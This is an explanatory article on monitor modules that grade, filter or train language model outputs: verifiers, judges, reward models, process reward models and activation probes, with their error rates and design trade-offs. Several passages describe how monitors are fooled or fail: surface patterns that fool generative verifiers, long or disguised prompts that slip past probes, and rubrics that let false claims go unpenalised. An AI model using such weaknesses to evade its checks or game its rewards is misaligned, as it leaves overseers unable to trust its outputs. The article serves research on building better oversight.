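# Monitor modules that check and fine-tune language model outputs: how they are built and how they fail

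## What a separate monitor is and what it is used for

A monitor module is a program or model that assesses the output of a separate language model. Its assessments are used to decide whether to show an answer, which of several answers to keep, or how to change the language model. Developers use monitors to grade answers to math problems, test generated code, rate essays and stop chatbots from giving dangerous instructions.

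A monitor is a separate model or program that checks the output of a language model, called the generator. If the generator answers mathematics questions, the monitor might be a second language model that reads each question and answer and marks the answer right or wrong. It could also be a short program that compares the final number with an answer key. Researchers call a monitor a verifier if it checks correctness, a judge if it is a language model that assesses outputs in words or with a score, a classifier if it sorts outputs into categories such as harmful and harmless, and a reward model if it produces a number for use in training.

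The monitor makes mistakes too, so some developers add a meta-validator, which checks the monitor's assessments. If the monitor reports an error in line 3 of a solution, the meta-validator checks whether that error exists. The paper on the mathematics model DeepSeekMath-V2 calls this meta-verification.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how probable each next word is given the text so far. Fine-tuning adjusts those weights after the main training, using a smaller body of material chosen for a particular purpose. In the simplest version, the developer collects questions with good answers, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make such answers more probable. The good answers can come from people or from the model itself. If they come from the model, something has to pick them out from the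 rest of its output, which is one job for a monitor.

Reinforcement learning is a form of fine-tuning that needs no example answers. The generator writes its own answers, each receives a reward, and the algorithm makes the better-rewarded ones more probable. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop for Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for mathematics and code. The generator writes a group of answers to one question, say eight, and the monitor gives each right answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer a 0. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If three of the eight answers are right, the average is 0.375, and the right answers end up with about +1.29 each and the wrong ones with about −0.77. The update then makes the three right answers more probable and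 the five wrong ones less probable. If all eight receive the same reward, the differences from the average are zero and the generator learns nothing from that question.

### Filtering and training

A monitor used for filtering acts on the generator's answers without changing the generator. It may block a wrong answer, pick the best of several or send the question back for another attempt. Because the generator doesn't change, a mistake by the monitor affects only one answer, and the old monitor's mistakes don't carry over when a developer replaces it with a better one.

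In training, the monitor's score changes the generator's weights. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes how, in reinforcement learning, rejecting a correct answer penalises the generator for behaviour that deserved a reward, and accepting an incorrect one rewards it for being wrong. These effects stay in the generator after the developer has switched the monitor off, and they reach users whose questions the monitor never saw.

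### Two kinds of error, and one number for both

Suppose the generator answers 1,000 questions, 700 of them correctly. The base rate, which is the share of bad outputs before any monitor acts, is therefore 30%. The monitor passes 30 of the 300 wrong answers, so its wrong acceptance rate, *a*, is 0.10. It stops 70 of the 700 right answers, so its wrong rejection rate, *b*, is also 0.10.

When the monitor is used as a filter, it lets through 660 answers, of which 630 are right, so accuracy rises from 70% to about 95%. The user still sees 30 wrong answers and doesn't see 70 right ones. If the monitor's marks were used in training, they would reward those 30 wrong answers and penalise those 70 right ones.

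A single figure combines the two rates:

J = 1 − *a* − *b*

Here J, which statisticians call Youden's index, is 0.80. Rad and colleagues explain that a monitor with a J of 1 is perfect, one with a J of 0 does no better than chance, and one with a negative J favours bad answers over good ones.

In practice, *a* and *b* can be far apart. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of verifier errors, reports a rule-based program that rejected 10.4% of correct answers on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones, which gives a J of 0.896. Programs of this kind mostly fail by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form. In one audit that the survey cites, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct, and most often they had been rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation. The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, so it is not the wrong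 rejection rate *b*, which is a share of the correct ones.

Either rate alone can be misleading. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) includes a test in which two harm classifiers never received the content in a form they could read. Each classifier blocked none of 200 harmless inputs, so *b* was a perfect 0, but it also blocked none of 100 harmful ones, so *a* was 1 and J was 0.

The phrase "false positive" also has opposite meanings in two parts of this literature. "Positive" refers to whatever the monitor is meant to detect. An answer checker is meant to detect correct answers, so its false positive is a bad answer that it accepts, which is how Rad and colleagues use the phrase. A harm classifier is meant to detect harm, so its false positive is a harmless output that it stops, as in *0%, 45%, or 99%*.

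| What the monitor does | Plain name | For an answer checker | For a harm classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes a bad output | Wrong acceptance (*a*) | False positive | False negative, or miss |
| Stops a good output | Wrong rejection (*b*) | False negative | False positive |

A "false positive rate of 2%" therefore describes a safety problem in one paper and a nuisance to users in another.

### Why a separate module might help

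One reason is that checking an answer can be easier than producing it. Solving a Sudoku may take a long search, but checking a finished grid takes one pass over the rows, columns and boxes. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and measured "verifier gain", which is the accuracy of the answers the monitor accepts minus the generator's accuracy without it. In the example above, the gain is about 25 percentage points. Gains were larger for mathematics and logic puzzles than for questions of fact, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it.

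The advantage also appears in hard mathematics. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models write solutions to difficult open-ended problems and then check their own steps, with human annotators as the standard. Each model consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. The result is modest but real, because a model that approved every step would have scored the same on both.

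For facts, the advantage of checking over producing depends on how much the model has read about them. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, fine-tuned eight open models on invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease, and tested them as training went on. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it, and they kept the ability to confirm it better when training moved on to unrelated material. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a matching pattern on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. They could neither confirm nor produce facts with little written coverage, could only confirm those with more, and could do both for those with the most.

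In the same experiments, models trained on a changed fact gave the new answer when asked but still accepted the old answer as well as the new one, so a monitor built from such a model would approve outdated answers.

Checking an answer can be harder than producing one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that producing an answer gets easier as the number of correct answers grows, because only one is needed, while a checker has to judge borderline cases. For example, most people can quickly name a tall building but would find it harder to decide whether a particular building counts as tall.

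The other reason to use a separate module is that models judge output less accurately when they produced it in the same conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write software patches and rate whether they were correct. When a patch appeared in a new conversation, as something a user had pasted in, a working patch had a 99% chance of scoring above a broken one. That figure fell to 92% when the model rated a patch from its own earlier turn, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in a single reply. Stating who had written the patch made little difference. In one test of insecure code, models were five times more likely to approve their own work when they rated it in the same conversation. The tasks were simple, and the size of the effect in long agent sessions is unknown, but the problem is easily addressed by copying the output into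 a new conversation before asking for a rating.

The evidence is less settled on whether models favour their own writing in general. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that, of 20 judge models, eight favoured their own output, nine marked it down and three showed no measurable bias either way. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a newer multilingual benchmark, found favouritism in most pairings where the judge and generator were the same model or came from the same family. The task seems to matter. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026), four models showed little or no such bias when they revised their own drafts against machine-checkable instructions.

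Whether a monitor is too lenient on its own mistakes is a more useful question, and the evidence on it is more consistent. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that, on questions about medical images, models on average preferred their own answers more strongly when those answers were wrong. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that most models miss errors in their own output but correct the same errors when they come from outside. A fresh context does not fully fix this, because a new copy of the model has the same gaps in its knowledge. Lu and colleagues found that monitors accepted more wrong answers the more the generator's solutions resembled their own. Checking by a model from a different family brought the largest gains, and self-checking the smallest.

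### When a model rejects its own answers

Two findings have nearly the same name. Davidson and colleagues use "generation-verification gap" to mean that a model is better at checking outputs than at producing them. The "generator-validator gap" is an inconsistency in which a model gives an answer and then labels it wrong when asked to validate it. One model can have both gaps, and the inconsistency limits how far anyone can rely on the model's advantage at checking.

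Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, give an example from September 2023. ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, but answered "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. They wanted to measure how common this was, but a model that always said its answers were right would look perfectly consistent. On some tasks they therefore asked the generator for a deliberately wrong answer half the time, and on others they had the validator choose between two options in random order. In both cases, guessing would score 50%.

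In tests run in June 2023, GPT-4 agreed with itself 76% of the time on average across five tasks. Agreement was 95% on trivia questions, 62% on an arithmetic puzzle, and 52%, about chance, on a task with conflicting instructions. High agreement doesn't imply high accuracy, since a model can be wrong in both roles and still agree with itself. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the 76% figure shows that the problem exists but may not hold for current models.

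Training can reduce the inconsistency. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-30B, a weaker open model, only on examples where its own answer and verdict agreed, which raised its consistency from 60% to 93%. Both its answers and verdicts also became more accurate on average, without any human labels.

In July 2026, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* that the gap was still present, and that some of it came from the way researchers had measured it. They compare how likely a generator is to write an answer with how confidently the same model validates it. But a correct answer can be improbable merely because people seldom say it. For example, a model asked for a noble gas will rarely write "oganesson", though a good validator should accept it.

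Their correction takes the log-probability of an answer and subtracts the log-probability of the same answer when the prompt asks for an incorrect one. A second version, which takes less compute, subtracts the answer's log-probability when no question is given. Without any training, the second version raised the correlation between the two roles from 0.16 to 0.44 for a small Gemma model on an instruction-following test. On a coding test with a larger Gemma model, however, it lowered the correlation from 0.34 to 0.22, while the first version raised it slightly.

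Rodriguez and colleagues then trained generators to rank answers as their own validators did, using some labelled examples to keep both accurate. On the coding test, the correlation between generator and validator reached 0.76, against 0.49 for the best earlier method, and the validators' accuracy held or improved. But they scored fixed sets of candidate answers, so they did not show that the answer a user would receive gets better.

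### Where the idea came from

The mathematics example follows *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), in which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI trained one model to solve school problems and another to pick the best of many solutions. They called verification "a simpler task than generation in general" and kept the models separate to stop the generator from overfitting, or fitting its training examples too closely.

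Seth Herd applied a similar division of labour to agents, programs that prompt a language model repeatedly to make plans and act through software tools. In Herd's 2023 proposal, internal independent review, the agent calls a fresh instance of a language model before it acts on a plan. In response to scripted prompts, this instance assesses how likely the plan is to meet its goals, how it could fail and what its worst side effect might be. Further instances estimate the probability of those outcomes, and ordinary code averages the estimates. If the expected harm is too great, the agent has to revise the plan or ask a person. Herd compares the reviewer to a newcomer who joins a committee for one decision without having heard the discussion that led to it.

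Herd's reviewer can veto a plan, whereas Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model critique answers against written principles, uses the critiques to fine-tune the model. Herd expected developers to build plan reviews anyway, because they also catch plans that simply wouldn't work, but did not think they were reliable enough to make an agent safe to run unsupervised. Reviewers share the underlying model's blind spots, wording inside a plan can sway them, and developers have reason to weaken a review that costs too much or vetoes too often.

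Claude Code, a programming agent, now uses a similar check, but on single actions rather than the whole plans of action Herd had in mind. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, a classifier screens each action for destructive effects, such as mass deletion of files, before it runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that this check would replace case-by-case human approval as the default on most subscription plans, and reported that it had caught more dangerous commands than manual review in the company's own testing.

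## Choosing and training the monitor

Anyone building a monitor has to decide what counts as a good output, how much of the generator's work the monitor will read, what kind of program the monitor will be, and where its training labels will come from. The definition of a good output comes first, because a monitor that applies the wrong definition perfectly still rewards the wrong answers.

### The criterion

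Where a question has one correct answer, the criterion that takes the fewest resources to apply is a reference answer, or key, that a program can compare with the generator's answer. According to *Checking the Checkers*, at least 99% of the mathematics answers that such programs accept are correct, and they accept 86% to 93% of all correct answers. On general science questions, they accept only 35% to 58% of correct answers. Acceptance also depends heavily on settings. In one audit the survey cites, four configurations of widely used checkers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. The key can also be wrong. In a sample of tasks that call for a database query, 62% had annotation errors.

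Code usually comes with a test suite. Tests check what a program does, whatever its style, so they avoid the formatting problems of answer keys, but they miss any fault that they don't exercise. When researchers gave HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, 80 times as many tests, pass rates fell by as much as 29%. Extra tests can also reject correct programs. For MBPP, a similar set, the original tests passed 15.3% of the programs that extended tests rejected, but only about half of those programs were wrong. In another study in the survey, language models wrote new tests to close such gaps, but 61.9% of the time the tests wrongly rejected the known correct solution. Similarly, proof checkers such as Lean certify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem.

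Many questions, such as requests for medical advice, have no single right answer. For these a developer can write a rubric, which is a list of criteria for one particular prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write rubrics for about 40,000 medical and science questions. Each criterion is a yes-or-no statement with a label: essential, important, optional, or a pitfall to avoid. A judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the simpler of two scoring methods divides the weight of those criteria by the total weight:

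reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't. The weight wⱼ is 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

One rubric covers how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis. It has two essential criteria, three important ones, an optional one and a pitfall, with a total weight of 5.3. An answer that met all of them except the essential one about a safe dose would still score 4.3/5.3, or 0.81, a high mark for advice that could harm the patient. In the other method, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10. This gives up control over the weights, but it trained better models overall.

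Gunjal and colleagues also tested how much the source of the rubric matters. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and tested it on 1,000 others. When the reward was just a judge's 1-to-10 rating, the trained model scored 23.9%. Giving the judge a reference answer raised the score to 31.7%. Rubrics that a language model wrote without seeing a reference answer gave a similar score, 32.0%. Rubrics written with access to the reference answer raised it to 35.9%, slightly above the 34.8% from the physicians' rubrics.

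The choice of model to write the rubric matters, as well as the reference. In a separate comparison without references, rubrics written by GPT-4o led to a score of 34.2%, compared with 32.4% for those by o3-mini, which closes about half of the gap. Broader rubrics also helped, since keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%. Removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%, so careful weighting may not be worth the effort. In the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini both gave the rewards and graded the test answers, so some of the gain may come from answers that suit that particular judge. But rubrics also beat bare ratings by a relative 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test scored with an answer key.

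Most rubrics reward an answer for including certain content and seldom penalize it for including undesirable content. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that 90.2% of the criteria in its own rubrics reward the presence of some content, and 8.6% reward the absence of something undesirable. In HealthBench, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%. Under such a rubric, an answer can cover every item and add a false claim without losing points. Adding more pitfalls, the criteria that penalize mistakes, might not help. When Gunjal and colleagues removed theirs, the score didn't change. They suspect that a model writing a rubric is poor at guessing which mistakes another model will make.

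If no reference answer exists, a model can write a substitute. In *Compute as Teacher* (2025), a model synthesises a "pseudo-reference", and an unchanged copy of the starting model derives yes-or-no criteria from it. If the pseudo-reference for a health question recommends changes in diet, exercise and a medical follow-up, the criteria are whether an answer includes those recommendations. Any mistake in the pseudo-reference becomes a criterion, and the judge then scores answers against it.

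A written policy applies the same rules to every output. It works better for prohibitions, such as a ban on instructions for making weapons, than for judging quality. Gunjal and colleagues tried using one fixed list of general criteria, such as "response is concise", for all prompts. Training with this list produced worse models than training with rubrics for individual prompts, because the list missed what each question required. But a policy is easy to change. *RewardAnything* (2025) trains a reward model that takes principles as input along with each prompt, so a developer can rewrite them without retraining the monitor.

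### What the monitor reads

A monitor that checks only the final answer will pass a correct answer even if the generator reached it by faulty reasoning. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, had people check the working behind correct answers from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. A substantial share of these answers had errors in the working, and the share grew with the difficulty of the problems. Such errors hardly matter to a user who only wants the number, but they matter a lot if the user will rely on the working or the task is a proof.

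A monitor that checks every step can locate the first mistake, which helps with repairing an answer and gives more detailed feedback in training. This requires a rule for where one step ends and the next begins (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues split solutions at blank lines). It also requires labels for individual steps, which are harder to get than labels for answers.

Some monitors read the whole conversation, because a chat may be harmful even when no single message is. Others read the generator's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. The generator computes these anyway, so reading them adds very little computation, but the developer needs access to the model's internals. Such a monitor also works with only one generator and usually needs retraining when that generator changes.

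### Classifiers and judges

A scoring classifier, also called a discriminative verifier, gives a score between 0 and 1, whereas rules and test suites give only a 0 or a 1. Its builder takes a language model and adds an output that produces a single number, z, instead of the next word. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns z into the score. Training on labelled solutions pushes the score towards 1 for correct solutions and towards 0 for incorrect ones. The classifier needs only one pass over the text and produces no explanation for its score.

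A judge responds in words, which code converts into a score. The judge may write "pass" or "fail", or give a rating that the code rescales to between 0 and 1. The prompt can also ask whether the answer is correct, and the code can then use the probability that the judge assigns to the word "Yes", which keeps some information about the judge's confidence.

In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) compared these designs by fine-tuning small Gemma models, now several generations old, on correct and incorrect solutions. One version was a scoring classifier. Another answered "Yes" or "No" directly, with the probability of "Yes" as its score. A third, the reasoning verifier, wrote out a check of the solution before answering. It did this 32 times for each solution, and its score was the average probability of "Yes".

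In one example, two streaming services cost $10 a month each, with 20% off for taking both. The solution charges $8 for the pair instead of $16. The classifier gave this solution a score of 0.999. The reasoning verifier calculated the expected price, found the mismatch and gave the solution a score of 0.0015.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Gemini 1.0 Pro solved 73% of the problems with a single answer and 93.4% when the reasoning verifier picked from 16 answers. Its score rose from 28% to 44.6% on MATH, a set of harder competition problems, with 32 solutions to pick from, and from 5% to 45.3% on two word-manipulation tasks. These gains are relative to a single answer, so they include what any reasonable selection method would have added. The reasoning verifier's advantage over the classifier depended on the task. On MATH, where neither had trained on such problems, the verifier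 needed about five solutions to match the classifier's result with 32. On GSM8K, where both had trained, it needed about 13 to match the classifier's result with 16.

The version that answered without reasoning did about as well as the classifier or slightly better, so most of the benefit came from writing out the check. Writing checks also takes a lot of compute, since 32 checks for each of 32 solutions make 1,024 for one question. But two checks per solution were already more accurate than one, so a developer can use far fewer than 32. Adding some examples of solving problems to the verifier's training improved its checking, although too many made it worse.

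The case for classifiers is that they are harder to fool. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that model-based verifiers were more accurate than rules on fixed sets of answers but more open to reward hacking. Classifiers resisted reward hacking much better than generative verifiers did. *Checking the Checkers* reports that simple patterns in an answer fooled generative verifiers in up to 77.9% of cases, while classifiers stayed robust. This difference may not matter much when the monitor only filters honest attempts at mathematics, but it matters far more when training rewards whatever the monitor accepts.

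### Process reward models

A process reward model is usually a classifier that gives a score at the end of every step instead of one score for the whole solution. To compare solutions, the developer has to reduce each solution's step scores to one number. If four steps score 0.95, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9, multiplying them gives 0.23, taking the lowest gives 0.3 and taking the last gives 0.9. The solution therefore gets a low score under the first two methods and a high score under the third.

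The right way to combine step scores depends on what they mean. If each score is the probability that its step is correct, it makes sense to multiply the scores or use the lowest, and *SCAN* (2025) uses the lowest. But some scoring models are trained on labels that record how often a model reaches the right answer when it continues from a given step. Their score for the last step already reflects the earlier steps, and Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that using it alone worked better for such models than multiplying all the scores.

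Process reward models, which score each step of a solution, often miss a wrong step when the final answer is correct. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues tested them on solutions of this kind. Nine models, including two that the researchers had trained on existing data, found the wrong step in 4% to 38% of cases on average. The two models released with the paper found it in 54% and 58%. Four of the models gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of responses, which suggests that they were mostly scoring the answer.

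A general reasoning model with a good prompt did better still. ProcessBench tests whether a monitor can find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. The larger of the two released models scored 78.3 on it, while OpenAI's o1-mini, with no special training for the task, scored 87.9. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues had found that their small trained verifiers beat a larger prompted judge, but that judge was Gemini 1.0 Pro, which predates reasoning models. In 2026 it makes sense to try a current model with a prompt first, and to train a monitor only if the prompted one is too slow, too expensive or too easy to fool.

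### Probes

A probe is a very small classifier that reads the generator's activations. In its simplest form, it multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and applies the sigmoid:

score = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations and w is the list of weights. The b in this formula is a bias term, a constant learned in training that shifts every score up or down, not the wrong rejection rate *b*. If w·h is 2.4 and the bias term is −1, the score is σ(1.4), or 0.80. The developer sets a threshold, and the system flags anything that scores above it.

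The generator produces a separate list of activations for every token (a word or part of a word), so the probe has to combine many scores into one. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found this to be the main difficulty in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their probes check users' prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash for requests to help with cyberattacks. They left testing probes on the model's outputs to future work.

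The simplest way to combine the token scores is to average them, but in a long prompt the average hides a short harmful passage. If a prompt has 900,000 tokens of ordinary code at −1 each and 100 tokens of a harmful request at +9 each, the average is −0.999, which gives an overall score of 0.27, so the prompt passes. Using the highest token score instead gives an overall score of almost 1, but then any one of the 900,000 tokens in a harmless prompt could set off a false alarm. In the tests, a probe that averaged missed 99.1% of the attacks in long prompts, and one that used the highest-scoring tokens missed none but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

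Kramár and colleagues settled on a compromise, a probe that takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. It missed 3.0% of attacks in long prompts and flagged 1.2% of harmless ones, although they had trained it only on short prompts. Training another probe on long prompts gave a slightly lower overall error but took 22 times the resources. The design mattered more than luck in training. Switching from the averaging probe to the best design cut a typical run's overall error from 6.4% to 2.5%, while choosing the best of 100 runs of the same design usually cut it by about 0.3 percentage points.

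The overall error is a weighted average in which a false alarm on an ordinary prompt counts ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. The chosen probe had an error of 2.64%. Gemini models prompted for the same task had errors of 2.04% (Flash), 2.21% (Pro) and 3.71% (Flash Lite), and eight alternative prompts did not significantly improve them. Kramár and colleagues say in one place that the probe performs better than language models, but in these results its error was slightly higher than those of Flash and Pro. Its great advantage is that it cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as they did.

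The probe was also weaker against some attacks than the average suggests. It missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns, compared with 14% for Flash, and 42% of attacks that another model had disguised, compared with 21% for Flash.

A cascade combines both kinds of monitor, a probe and a language model. The probe scores every prompt. The system accepts the probe's decision when the score is very low or very high, and the language model decides the cases in between. With Flash as the second stage, Kramár and colleagues got a lower error than with Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Most of the differences between settings were within the margin of error, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. Google has since put probes based on this work into the public version of Gemini.

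### The kinds compared

| Kind | Cost per output | What it can cover | Usual direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-matching rule | Almost nothing | Questions with a short, known answer | Stops good answers in an unexpected form |
| Test suite | Running the program | Code | Passes faults that no test exercises; tests written by models often stop good code |
| Scoring classifier | One pass through a language model | Whatever its training labels cover | Varies |
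| Judge | One written reply, or many | Anything that a prompt or rubric can describe | Passes bad answers |
| Process reward model | One pass, with a score for each step | Reasoning in separate steps, mostly mathematics | Varies |
| Probe | Almost nothing beyond running the generator | One generator with accessible internals | Depends on the threshold and on how it combines tokens |

The last column gives tendencies, and individual monitors can differ. *Checking the Checkers* cites a mathematics reward model that passed only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) found that three process reward models tended to pass wrong steps and two others tended to reject right ones. One model from each group was trained on labels made by the same method, so the labeling method alone doesn't determine which error a model tends to make.

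Because rules tend to reject too many correct answers and judges to accept too many wrong ones, *From Accuracy to Robustness* recommends combining them where rules alone fall short. A common arrangement accepts whatever the rule accepts and sends the rest to a model. This helps only if the model accepts few wrong answers. The MATH-500 rule described earlier, with *b* = 0.104 and no wrong acceptances, has a J of 0.896. For a language model judge on the same benchmark, *Checking the Checkers* reports *a* = 0.336 and *b* = 0.162, so J is 0.502. If the judge made errors at its usual rates on the answers that the rule rejected, the combination would lower *b* to 0.104 × 0.162, or 0.017, but raise *a* to 0.336. J would then be 0.647, well below the rule's 0.896. To raise J above the rule's, the judge would have to accept fewer than about 8.7% of wrong answers.

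### Where the labels come from

Rules and prompted judges need no training labels. Classifiers, process reward models and probes learn from examples that people or automated processes have labeled good or bad, and they also learn the mistakes in those labels.

The easiest way to label a solution is to check its final answer against the answer key. This works fairly well, though *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) notes that it occasionally misgrades a solution. Monte Carlo estimation extends this method to individual steps. A model completes the solution from a given step several times, say eight, and the step counts as correct if any of the completions reaches the right final answer.

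This method can mislabel a step in two ways. The model may recover from a wrong step and get the right answer, or it may fail to finish from a correct one. Suppose that in a hard problem it succeeds one time in five from a correct step. The chance that all eight attempts fail is 0.8⁸, or 17%, so about one correct step in six gets the wrong label. If it succeeds only one time in twenty, the share is 66%. The label therefore depends on how strong the completing model is. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) identifies this as the basic flaw, since a step's correctness does not depend on which model continues from it.

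Zhang, Zheng and colleagues trained the same kind of process reward model on Monte Carlo labels, on labels from a language model judge and on human labels, then tested all three versions on ProcessBench. The benchmark's F1 score is the harmonic mean of how often the monitor finds the first wrong step in a flawed solution and how often it recognises a correct solution. Training on 860,000 Monte Carlo samples gave an average F1 of 40.1. Judge labels on the same data gave 46.5, and only 264,000 human-labelled samples gave 56.5.

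The monitors also made different kinds of errors. On olympiad problems, the monitor trained on Monte Carlo labels recognised only 41% of correct solutions, which would be expected if many correct steps in hard problems had been mislabelled. The monitor trained on judge labels recognised 97% of correct solutions but found the first wrong step in only 25% of flawed ones. For the monitor trained on human labels, the figures were 87% and 36%.

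A developer who tested these monitors only by having them pick the best of eight answers would have ranked them in the opposite order. The Monte Carlo version averaged 65.9%, the judge version 65.3% and the human version 64.9%, all below the 66.2% achieved by a simple majority vote among the eight answers. The test counts any correct final answer as a success, even if the working is faulty, so a monitor can score lower if it rejects answers with faulty working.

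Keeping only the samples where two labelling methods agree is an improvement that takes little extra work. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues kept the solutions in which Monte Carlo estimation and the judge placed the error at the same step, which left about 40% of the data. A monitor trained on this subset clearly outperformed the one trained on Monte Carlo labels and roughly matched the one trained on all the judge's labels.

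Human labels did best in this comparison, but they also contain errors. *Let's Verify Step by Step* introduced the dataset they came from, PRM800K, which has about 800,000 step labels across 75,000 solutions. Annotators marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, with neutral for ambiguous cases. Anyone using the data has to count neutral steps as either good, which makes the monitor more lenient, or bad, which makes it stricter. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) puts the share of wrong labels at about 20%, and *Checking the Checkers* repeats the figure. This estimate is rough at best, because it rests on a comment in the dataset's public issue tracker rather than an audit in either paper.

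A monitor can still classify steps accurately when 20% of its training labels are wrong. If the mistakes are random, a well-trained classifier will learn to score correct steps at about 0.8 and wrong steps at about 0.2, so a threshold of 0.5 still separates them. But multiplying the step scores can rank a wrong solution above a correct one. A correct ten-step solution gets 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, while a three-step solution with one wrong step gets 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or about 0.13. Using each solution's lowest step score instead would avoid this. Mistakes that follow a pattern are worse, because the monitor learns the pattern. If annotators tend to mark confident-sounding steps as correct, the monitor will too.

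Synthetic labels, which come from another model, are more reliable for some judgements than for others. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a process reward model for systems that search for documents before answering, using labels from QwQ-32B. Human annotators agreed with 84% of the labels. In a second audit, by a frontier model, Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect) was 0.82 for steps that give an answer, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning, where the label depends on whether a passage adds "new useful information". Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of this audit, but labels based on similarly vague criteria may also be unreliable.

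Reference answers improve synthetic training examples as well as rubrics. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues used Gemini 1.0 Pro to write the checks they trained their reasoning verifier on. Discarding checks with the wrong verdict wasn't enough, because a guess between "Yes" and "No" is right half the time. When Gemini was also given a correct solution to each problem, the verifier trained on its checks picked a correct answer from 16 candidates on 91.7% of GSM8K problems, compared with 87.8% without the reference solutions. Training on several checks per solution helped further, probably because errors in individual checks partly cancelled out.

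*RewardAnything* takes its labels from several judges and keeps the longest ranking of answers that a minimum number of judges agree on. This removes mistakes that only one judge makes, but not those that related models share. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes step labels from the proof checker Lean instead of judges, and uses them to train a verifier that reads proofs in ordinary language. These labels are only as accurate as the match between each written step and its formal version, which Lean cannot check.

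## Measuring how often the monitor is wrong

A monitor's score on a public benchmark poorly predicts its error rates on a particular generator's outputs. To find those rates, a developer samples the generator's outputs, labels them by a method more reliable than the monitor, and estimates *a* and *b* separately, each with a margin of error. The developer then sets the threshold, and repeats the procedure when the generator changes.

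### Sampling and labelling

The sample should come from the current generator, answering the kinds of prompts it will receive in use. If 1% of outputs are bad, a random sample of 1,000 contains only about ten bad ones, far too few to estimate *a*. Labelling only the outputs that the monitor flagged doesn't help, because every wrong acceptance is among the outputs it didn't flag.

One compromise is to label a larger share of the suspicious outputs and give more weight to the few labelled outputs from the rest. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends checking how much precision is lost through this weighting by dividing the square of the weights' sum by the sum of their squares. If 90 labelled outputs have a weight of 1 and ten have a weight of 50, the result is about 14, so the 100 labels give an estimate roughly as precise as 14 labels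 from a random sample would.

The labels also need checking. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, GPT-4o labelled 8,000 mathematics answers by comparing them with an answer key, and on a sample of 1,000 it agreed almost perfectly with human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93). Few tasks are that easy to label, and when bad outputs are rare, even small labelling errors distort *a*. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 outputs are bad and the monitor passes ten of them, so *a* is 10%. If the labeller catches all 100 but also marks 2% of the good outputs as bad, 198 good outputs are counted as bad. The monitor rightly passes about 196 of these, so the measured *a* is 206/298, or 69%. Rechecking every output where the label and the monitor disagree would remove most of this error.

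### Estimating the two rates

If the monitor passes 20 of 200 bad outputs, the estimate of *a* is 10%, and the 95% Wilson interval, a standard margin of error for proportions, runs from 6.6% to 14.9%. If it passes 2 of 20, the estimate is still 10%, but the interval runs from 2.8% to 30.1%. Even a monitor that passes none of 100 bad outputs could have a true *a* of up to about 3%. The estimate of *b* works the same way but uses only the good outputs.

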